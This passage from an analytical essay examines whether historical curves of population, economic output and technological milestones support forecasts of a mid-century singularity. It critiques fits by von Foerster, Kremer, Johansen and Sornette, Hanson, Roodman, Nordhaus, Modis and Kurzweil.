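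Total population responded slowly because births depend on how many women are of childbearing age as well as on how many children each has. The large generations born in the 1950s and 1960s were still growing up and having children, so the population kept rising quickly even as families shrank. As a result, although people began having fewer children in the 1960s, the total did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

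One of von Foerster's readers had seen this possibility at once. MacEachern found a letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent to von Foerster in November 1960, after reading about the paper in *Time*. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". She said that unsafe birth control and the law had left some women with no choice. She was herself pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said. She had identified the variable that mattered, which was whether women could choose how many children to have. The 24 population estimates could not reveal its effect because families had not yet changed how many children they had.

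The fall in fertility shows that society can bend a growth curve that had held for centuries. It is weaker evidence that institutional inertia, the slowness with which organisations, laws and habits adapt, can do the same, because growth slowed when people changed a habit, and they changed it quickly by historical standards. A forecaster who expected people to go on behaving as they always had would have agreed with von Foerster.

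### Did the authors believe it?

According to several reassessments published around 13 November 2026, calling the paper a failed prediction misreads it. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), a reply to Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), wanted to show that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

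The paper supports much of this. It predicts the blow-up only if growth continues as before, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. The authors calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggested method. This reading was already in print in 1960, when TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

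The authors urged people to control population growth, but they also thought a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to set up and expected the gap between births and deaths to keep widening, so it goes too far to say they predicted what happened. MacEachern is careful about von Foerster's full intention, which remains uncertain because von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never broke character, even when he answered his critics in *Science*. The birth rate then fell by about half, as the authors had asked, but it fell through the separate decisions of millions of families, none of them aiming at a total, and without anyone operating a peoplo-stat for the world.

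If the paper was a warning and not a forecast, its authors deserve less criticism, but the method is no more reliable, because the trend ended about sixty years before the date the formula gave.

### A new curve with a peak in 2030

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refits the record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that no single law covers the whole period. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, when the number of people added each year quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes this jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He finds the steep hyperbola only from 1700 to 2000, and it reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960.

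This refit undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. The curve that Yakovenko fits to the centuries before 1700 becomes infinite in the year 3130. On modern estimates, a forecaster in Elizabeth's time would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because the growth law was about to change. That change made growth faster, so a break in a trend doesn't always mean a slowdown.

To deal with the years after 2000, Yakovenko changes the formula so that it never reaches infinity:

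N = 2.63×10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the constant 32 has little effect and the curve closely follows the old hyperbola. Its effect dominates near 2030, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people instead of rising to infinity. Yakovenko attributes this to the time scale of growth, which had shrunk from thousands of years to about the length of a human life and could not shrink much further.

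The curve fits the past three centuries well, but it is symmetric about its peak, so population falls as fast as it rose. On the curve, world population drops to 5.82 billion by 2062, about the same as in 1998. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s. The UN's current estimate of about 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

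The projected decline is very hard to believe given current death rates. About 60 million people die each year. At that rate, 32 years with no births would reduce the population by about 1.9 billion, but the curve requires a fall of 2.4 billion. Deaths will increase as populations age, but unless mortality soared, the decline would still require very few births. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two late, but that would not make so steep a fall more plausible, because the formula reverses the earlier rise without calculating births or deaths.

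## Does the history of economic output point to a singularity near mid-century?

World population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, but the world economy might still be growing that way. Output depends on both population and output per person, and output per person has kept rising. Some forecasters have therefore fitted growth laws to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates that go back thousands of years. Their curves become infinite close to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson uses much the same figures but predicts a sudden jump to a faster but steady growth rate.

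### Why more people could mean faster growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave an economic reason to expect a hyperbola by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until it cancels any gain in income, so technology limits how many people the world can support. Later economists argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of them, because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

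Let N be population and A the level of technology.

1. Output is A·N^α. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population adjusts until output per person, A·N^(α−1), is back at subsistence. A is then proportional to N^(1−α), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
3. Technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of potential inventors, g·N.
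4. Population therefore grows at the percentage rate g·N/(1−α), which gives dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]·N².

That is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Since output per person stays at subsistence, total output follows the same curve.

The result holds even under a fairly pessimistic assumption about research. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to N^α, and Kremer puts α at roughly two-thirds. The exponent in the growth equation drops from 2 to about 1.67, so growth is still hyperbolic.

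Kremer's population figures fit the theory well between 1750 and 1960, when population rose by a factor of 4.2, from 720 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose by a factor of 4.5, from 0.45 to 2 per cent a year. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

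The loop works only while extra output leads to a larger population. In the simple model, this happens immediately. In Kremer's fuller version, population can grow only so fast, so income per person starts to rise once technology improves quickly enough. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, so population growth eventually falls and the acceleration ends.

Technology can keep improving after that, but its growth is no longer hyperbolic. Kremer discusses an equation from the economist Charles Jones in which technology grows at the rate g·N/A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, ideas become harder to find as technology advances. When population grows at a steady rate n, technological growth settles at n/(1−φ). With φ at 0.5, a population growing by 1 per cent a year supports technological growth of 2 per cent a year. If population stops growing, technological growth falls towards zero.

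Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) argues that the trend towards a singularity ended around 1960. For most of history before then, the time the world economy took to double had been shrinking towards zero. The slowdown appears in De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, which most of the forecasts below use in some way. By De Long's preferred figures, world output grew by 5.9 per cent a year in the 1960s, 3.9 per cent in the 1980s and 4.1 per cent in the 1990s.

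The cancellation may not be final. One reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people can copy AI systems, so human births need no longer limit the number of researchers. If output could buy researchers directly, that would replace the old feedback loop between population and output.

### Three extrapolations

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had the earliest of the mid-century dates. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they examined UN population estimates, De Long's output series and several stock-market indices, including a Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. They first fitted a simple curve that becomes infinite at a date estimated from the data. This gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index of US shares. They considered these dates unreliable and added oscillations that speed up as the curve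 approaches infinity, which reduced the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size.

Johansen and Sornette's headline date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, comes from repeating the oscillating fit on eight versions of the population data. Seven gave roughly the same date, but the version that stopped in 1970 did not. The margin describes how far the date moved as they added or dropped a few data points, and does not cover a second solution to the same equation, which fitted less well and gave 2079. Output contributed even less to the date, because the output series looked reasonably straight on the appropriate chart whether they assumed 2040, 2050 or 2060.

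The Dow fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, and in early 2026 it stood at about half the predicted level.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that friction and finite size always smooth out a real singularity, so a slowdown some 80 years beforehand was a sign that the transition had begun. By "singularity" they meant an abrupt change of regime, which need not lead to faster growth. That makes the idea hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth can be taken as evidence for it.

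*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as long stretches of steady exponential growth with rare jumps between them, rather than a single accelerating curve. Hanson fitted this model to 54 data points covering two million years, taken from De Long's series with newer estimates for prehistory. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. The model's average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004, but his model also has more adjustable parameters.

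To forecast the next jump, Hanson assumed it would resemble the earlier ones. Farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of one to two weeks.

The evidence for the timing is much weaker. Hanson asked how much the economy grew under each mode before the next arrived. Industry had already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming had, so the next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. He got a later date, 2072, by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as another mode. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. A version of the model that splits the industrial period in two gave dates from 1963 to 2162, with output in the next mode doubling every 18 days to every four years. Hanson's conclusion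 that a jump is likely within a century therefore rests on two transitions in human history and an analogy with evolution.

He tested the method on data that stopped in 1900. The version with the split industrial period forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. That version has since forecast too much growth. It put the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when world output should have been growing by between 5 and 6 per cent a year, and the rate should still have been rising. Output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 per cent a year. De Long's series also allows for new kinds of goods, but that adds only about 0.7 points.

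David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did the most careful statistical work. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted an equation in which output grows at a percentage rate proportional to output raised to a power B, where B is the growth equation's exponent minus 1. The equation also includes some depreciation and random shocks. The shocks matter because an early plague or a lucky invention changes the later path of output, and earlier fits had treated such events as errors around a fixed curve.

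For output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The exponent is therefore 1.55, compared with 2 in Kremer's simple model. The median blow-up date was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gave a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion would ever occur. That probability assumes the equation holds forever, because the model does not allow the law of growth to change.

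| Forecast | Data | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population | Blow-up | 2052 ± 10 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population | Blow-up | 2078 |
| Hanson, preferred model | Output since 2 million BCE | Jump | 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120 |
| Hanson, best hyperbola | Output since 2 million BCE | Blow-up | 2004 |
| Roodman, preferred model | Output since 10,000 BCE | Blow-up | 2047 (standard error 8) |
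| Roodman, longer series | Output since 1 million BCE | Blow-up | 2041 or 2060 |
| Roodman, population only | Population since 10,000 BCE | Blow-up | 2175 (standard error 48) |

The main problem with Roodman's date is that recent growth has been too slow. On a hyperbola with his value of B, a blow-up in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and 9 per cent by the end of 2026, but world output has lately grown by roughly 3 per cent a year. Roodman found the same problem when he compared each observation with the range his model predicted from the one before. Growth came out high during the industrial revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen steadily lower in the predicted range.

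The projected date also moves later as more data are added. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median blow-up date was 2031. Adding another 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. Using De Long's figures instead of his own, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022.

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047, but he thinks the result challenges the usual assumption that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He argues that standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows steadily by itself. Population is the natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. This is a fair objection to explaining modern growth by population alone. In a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human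 Trajectory* (2020), he adds that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation.

Still, the lack of an explanation for steady growth is a weak reason to expect acceleration. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that if new ideas get harder to find, growth speeds up only where more output leads to more people, which would make the lack of acceleration since 1880 unsurprising. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the fall in birth rates to explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest economies.

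### The same guesses behind different dates

The forecasts share much of their data, so their agreement on about 2050 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Hanson used De Long's output series and passed it to Johansen and Sornette. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, who relied mostly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman built his own output series but used the same atlas for population. De Long remarked that the long-run population estimates are all close together, which does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". Roodman explains that they are similar because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers over the decades.

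Estimates of ancient output are also based largely on population, so for most of the record, a curve fitted to output mainly reflects population. De Long had no usable world income figures for the years before 1820, so he estimated them from population growth. In data from after 1820, each additional percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he projected that relationship back a million years. He then spread a fourfold increase over the period since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and before 1500 he filled the gaps between a few estimates by making income rise with population.

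The agreement between the output and population series disappears in the past two centuries, where the two differ. Roodman's method projects a singularity in 2047 from output and in 2175 from population. When the method is applied to income per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, centered his criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) on the quality of the data. He argued that figures for the ancient economy are little better than guesses, and that history may show a few separate accelerations instead of a continuous one. There is little dispute about the first point. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes the method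 behind all six candidate population datasets as educated guesswork.

Kremer's own table gives some support to the second point. The growth rates below come from his population figures.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–AD 1000 | 50 million | 0.08% |
| 1000–1700 | 265 million | 0.12% |
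| 1700–1950 | 610 million | 0.57% |

The growth rate rose more than tenfold as farming spread and almost fivefold after 1700. Between those two jumps, population at the start of each period increased more than fiftyfold, but the growth rate only doubled. Kremer's simple model predicts that the rate would rise as much as population did. The pattern looks more like Hanson's distinct growth modes than a smooth hyperbola, although the figures are too uncertain to prove that history moved in steps.

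Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had tested the wrong thing. Garfinkel mainly argued against a growth rate exactly proportional to size, a B of 1, but any B above zero still leads to a singularity. This is mathematically right, but it doesn't support a mid-century date. Between 5000 BCE and 1700, the figures in the table imply a B of very roughly 0.2, and extending that relationship puts the singularity around 4,000 years after 1700. A mid-century date requires that the steep acceleration of the industrial era follow the same law as all earlier growth.

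Roodman also checked whether errors in the ancient data could have distorted his result. In one test he multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and later ones by smaller factors, and in another he divided by the same factors. The projected date stayed between 2043 and 2050. These tests cover the possibility that scholars have consistently guessed too high or too low, but they do not address Garfinkel's doubts about the general shape of the record, because smooth corrections leave that shape unchanged.

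Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had used the accelerating-growth story in his own writing, thought the past data fit that story reasonably but ambiguously, as he wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains why the interpretation matters for forecasts. If history is a series of growth modes, we should expect slower growth than a hyperbola implies for as long as the present mode lasts, and possibly a sudden change to a much faster mode.

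### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in modern statistics rather than extending ancient history. He considered a loop in which machines take the place of Kremer's extra people. Computers and software keep getting cheaper. If they can easily substitute for workers, firms use more of them, and capital (machines, buildings and software) earns a growing share of income. In the limit, capital does nearly all the work. Output then goes into building more capital, which produces more output, and growth no longer depends on adding workers.

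If capital substitutes poorly for labour, the loop fails, because workers remain the bottleneck however cheap the machines become. Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear in the US economy if a singularity of this kind were near:

1. Productivity growth should speed up. It had slowed, so this test failed.
2. Capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent. It was rising, so the test passed, but at about half a percentage point a year it would take roughly a century to get there.
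3. Capital goods should become cheap quickly. Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly, and the test failed.
4. The stock of capital should grow faster than output. It had been slipping relative to output, another failure.
5. Information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock. It did, and the test passed, though at the observed pace it would need more than a century to dominate.
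6. Wages should rise faster and faster, since each worker would have ever more capital to work with. Wage growth had slowed, and the test failed.

Several of these tests measure nearly the same thing, so a commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* reduced them to two pieces of evidence: productivity growth was not accelerating, and the trends that did point toward a singularity were too slow. The commenter doubted some details of the model, including its very high share of information capital, but not its general conclusion, and put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below one half on economic arguments alone.

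Productivity growth and capital's share of income are the decisive tests. An economic singularity would consist mostly of faster productivity growth, and a rising capital share is the mechanism that should cause it.

Productivity still shows no lasting acceleration. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming was about 2 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, close to the average annual growth since the 1940s. It grew at an annual rate of about 5 per cent in that quarter, but quarterly figures swing widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* looked at US growth since Kurzweil's forecasts and found that it exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

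Some evidence suggests that even exponential growth is too optimistic a description. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, and found that across countries and periods it rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. Constant gains correspond to an exponent of 0 in the growth equation, whereas hyperbolic growth requires an exponent above 1.

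Capital's share has moved in the direction that Nordhaus's second test requires. By the same bureau's figures, labour's share of non-farm business output fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A rising capital share can have causes other than automation, such as higher profits for firms with little competition. If labour's share kept falling by half a percentage point a year, it would take another 108 years to reach zero.

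Productivity figures can lag behind technology because firms need time to reorganise around it. But the larger limitation of Nordhaus's tests is that they are designed to detect a gradual approach. In Hanson's worked example, a new growth mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. Growth of 3 per cent a year would become 3.2 per cent, which is well within normal fluctuations. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. An economist who ran all six tests in 2040 would have had no warning. Today's slow productivity growth is therefore strong evidence that the world economy is not on a hyperbola towards 2047, but it does little to rule out a sudden jump.

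## Must every growth curve level off?

World population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s, and world output now grows far too slowly to follow one that ends in 2047. The physicist Theodore Modis would expect both, because he thinks that all natural growth follows S-curves and that an apparent exponential is only the lower part of one. Almost everyone, including Kurzweil, accepts that growth in a finite world has to stop at some point, but Kurzweil expects computing to reach its ceiling only after the Singularity. The forecasts therefore depend on how high the ceilings are, and on whether past growth gives any clue to them.

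### Growth under competition

Modis treats the logistic equation as a general law of growth. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until the grass runs short, and a new product spreads by word of mouth until most people who want it own it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gives the conditions as something that multiplies, a limited resource, and natural selection among those competing for it.

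Rabbits and grass clearly meet these conditions. It is harder to identify the limiting resource for computing per dollar. Physics must set some limit, but it may be many orders of magnitude away, in which case growth would follow an S-curve but level off too late to matter for 2045.

Modis argues, as a rule of thumb, that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. In his three examples (US oil, transistors on a chip and world population), this happens at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. By this rule, anything already transforming society can grow at most 14-fold more. Computing has broken the rule. It was plainly changing society by 2005, and by Kurzweil's figures a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005.

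The record of Modis's other S-curves is mixed. His best result concerns AIDS, which many people in the 1980s expected to spread without limit. The S-curve he fitted to US data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths. Deaths followed the curve until about 1995, then fell as treatment improved. His forecast for the internet failed. He expected the share of people online to stop at 72 per cent in the United States and, for the time being, at 33 per cent outside the US and the European Union. More than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. His curve for cumulative US oil production implied that yearly output would keep falling after the curve's midpoint, but in 2018 fracking pushed output above its 1970 record.

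Modis thinks society sets some of the ceilings. US deaths from car accidents stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades from the mid-1920s, while the number of cars kept rising. In his view, people tolerate a certain level of harm and push back when a trend exceeds it, mostly without planning to. He also expected computing power to fall far short of Kurzweil's ultimate figures, mainly because nobody would want so much of it, just as buyers stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. A lack of demand can end a trend, but computing has shown little sign of that so far.

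### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

At 5 per cent of its ceiling, a quantity on an S-curve grows only 5 per cent more slowly than a pure exponential. If the exponential grows by 10 per cent a year, the S-curve's growth rate falls from 9.9 to 9.5 per cent as the quantity rises from 1 to 5 per cent of its ceiling, which takes more than sixteen years. Ordinary year-to-year variation would hide a change this small. Comparing growth rates revealed the break in world population long before the totals did, but even that test is of little use this early on the curve.

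Modis's own work on population shows how wrong a fitted ceiling can be. His S-curve for population since the time of Christ levels off at 1,750 billion people around the year 2700. The curve he fitted to data since 1950 reaches about 9 billion by 2040 and is then close to its ceiling (Modis, 2026, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*). The two ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 200. Modis gave the higher one an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is more than 400 billion.

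He thinks the two curves are compatible, because the smaller one could be a single step in the larger, with further steps over many centuries. But that greatly weakens the claim that growth always levels off, because it allows the population to pause at 9 billion and then rise to more than a trillion.

### A bell curve for the history of change

Modis has also tried to fit the whole history of change with one curve. For the 2002 paper he combined 13 lists of important events, running from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, the change ΔC that a milestone brings depends only on the gap ΔT that follows it:

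ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the shared importance. Halving the gap doubles the change.

He plotted these changes against the milestones' numbers, 1 to 28, instead of their dates, and fitted two curves. The first was an exponential, on which each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. The second was a bell curve, which is the growth rate of an S-curve, and on it the gaps shrink until about 1990 and then lengthen. The data favoured the bell curve only weakly, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential.

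| | Exponential | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Next milestone after 1995 | 2009 | 2033 |
| The one after that | 2015 | 2078 |
| The third | 2018 | 2146 |

Using the bell curve, the 2002 paper predicted the next three milestones for 2038, 2083 and 2152. It seems to have counted the gaps from 2000, although it dated the last milestone, the internet, to 1995.

Twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted in an update that no comparable milestone had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, and took this as evidence against the exponential. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) added AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. The bell curve still did better, because that date is ten years before its forecast and fourteen years after the exponential's. But the result depends on which events count as milestones, and Modis decided that himself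 after making the forecasts.

The peak has also moved. The new fit covers 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and peaks between the internet and AI. Interpolating between the dates of those two milestones, as the 2002 paper did to get 1990, now puts the peak at about 2016. Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects the gaps between milestones to keep getting longer after that.

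So far, none of the 13 gaps between the 14 milestones is longer than the one before it. They range from 400,000 years between fire and language to 28 years between the internet and AI, so the whole falling side of the bell is extrapolation. Modis supports it with an analogy from physics, in which complexity rises and then falls as disorder increases, like the swirls in a cup of coffee as cream mixes in. He accepts that this relationship does not hold rigorously in all cases.

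### When a new S-curve takes over

Kurzweil agrees that each technology eventually reaches a limit, but he denies that progress stops there. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he calls the sequence of computing technologies a "cascade of S-curves". He argues that as the limits of one technology become apparent, the pressure to find another increases, and a successor takes over.

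Several times in computing, a new technology has taken over and kept performance growing. Whether that continues depends on when the successors arrive and how much they add. Suppose each technology multiplies performance by 1,000 and a new one takes over every 20 years. Performance then doubles every two years on average. If successors take 30 years to arrive, or arrive every 20 years but bring only a hundredfold gain, it doubles about every three years. If each technology brings half as many factors of ten as the one before, the gains are 1,000, then about 32, then 5.6, and so on. The combined gain never exceeds a factor of a million, however many technologies follow.

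The early part of the record does not distinguish these cases. After one complete S-curve, the forecaster knows only that the first technology multiplied performance by 1,000. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil accepted that anyone extending an exponential has to make sure that the technologies to sustain it are available and will not saturate. That requires an argument about engineering, which is why so much of his book is about three-dimensional circuits and the physical limits of computation.

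In passenger transport, no faster successor came. Kurzweil told Lanier that better communication had met much of the need for travel, so there was little pressure for something faster. He may well be right, but then a chain of technologies can end because people no longer want the next one enough.

Modis (2011) adds, in *there will be no singularity extended*, that "cascading S-curves involve slow-growth periods in between." But these pauses disappear if the new technology is already growing fast when the old one slows. He also argues that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, and that the lifetimes of its parts show how far along it is, because they are longest in the middle and shorter towards either end. He applied this to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, so by his reasoning later versions should have had shorter lives, and the series should run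 its course by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, about a year longer than XP.

### Why recent events crowd together

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in a well-known chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall roughly on a straight line leading to the present.

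The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that someone listing events can produce this line without any real acceleration, by spreading the events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. Such a timeline is a natural way to fit a long history onto a page.

1. Even spacing on such a scale means that each event is a fixed multiple of the age of the next.
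2. The gap between two neighbouring events is therefore a fixed fraction of the older one's age.
3. So the time to the next event is proportional to the time before the present, which is the straight line on the chart.

Modis's latest list fits this description closely. For each of the 12 milestones from fire to nuclear energy, the gap to the next one is between 44 and 90 per cent of the time then remaining until 2000, although the gaps shrink from 400,000 years to 46. A hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2000 would produce the same pattern. So we cannot tell from the list alone whether history accelerated towards the present or whether people remember more of what is recent.

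The method of grouping adds to the problem. Modis sorted his dates into intervals that lengthen steadily going back in time, and chose them so that each would contain one cluster. This tends to produce milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, whatever the underlying events. Agreement among many lists doesn't help much if their makers share the same habits of memory. In the 2025 paper, 25 of the 128 events came from ChatGPT, which was trained on human writing about history.

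The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same doubt in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He suggested that people and history books may give equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time, so that the period two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period four to eight lifetimes ago. Modis conceded in 2012 that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

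Kevin Kelly drew a further consequence in his blog essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, arguing that someone making the chart in 1800 would have seen the line lead to 1800. Kurzweil replied in 2006 that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended, and that the chart was only meant to show acceleration. That is a fair defence of his dates, which he took from computing, but it does not make the chart good evidence of acceleration. The growth rate of world population is better evidence, since it rose for centuries and can be seen without a list of great events.

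### Following whatever grows fastest

The futurist Alexander Chislenko noticed another kind of selection in 1998. Forecasters first tracked population, which grew hyperbolically for a time. When its growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, then to computer memory and speed. At each stage, he wrote, all of history seemed to lead up to the explosion of that one quantity, and people forgot they had recently felt the same about another.

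If many quantities follow S-curves that start at different times, the one growing fastest at any moment is likely to be in its steep middle stretch, with its slowdown still ahead. A forecaster who picks the most dramatic curve is therefore more likely than average to pick one that will soon slow down. A defender of such forecasts could reply that progress may work through a succession of these curves, with computing taking over from energy as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. But then the acceleration should appear in some broad total such as world output, and it has not appeared there since the 1960s.

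Cam Pedersen's half-satirical blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) carries selection to its limit. Pedersen collected five measures of AI progress: scores on a general-knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He fitted each one with a hyperbola,

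x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the blow-up date. He rejected exponentials because they have none, so any date he found was bound to be a singularity.

Four of the series gave no date. A straight line fitted them better, so fitting a hyperbola to them pushes t_s further and further into the future. Only the count of papers curved towards a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen, who wrote "I am aware this is unhinged," calculated that date to the millisecond and added a countdown clock. When a reader found that three of the test scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because the scores had never affected it.

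His serious conclusion is that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The data do not quite support that either. He fitted the logarithm of text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Test scores and shares of code are percentages, which cannot become infinite however good the machines get, so his choice of scale ruled out a singularity in those series from the start.

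### Do ideas get harder to find?

Growth curves might bend because of diminishing returns. Robin Hanson pointed out in a 1998 reply to Vinge that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Computers had made engineers far more capable over several decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' tasks had become harder too. Hanson also argued that a smarter or faster mind lowers the cost of some kinds of work once, which produces a single jump in output rather than permanently faster growth.

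Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first, so later discoveries take more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors measured this effect in computer chips. Thorstad reports that the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because firms put in far more labour and capital. In medicine, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

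Thorstad concludes that believers in an intelligence explosion carry a heavy burden of proof, because they have to show both that growth will speed up and that it will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Few processes have ever grown for long the way intelligence does in one model he discusses, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold after about eighteen months, and becomes infinite almost immediately afterwards.

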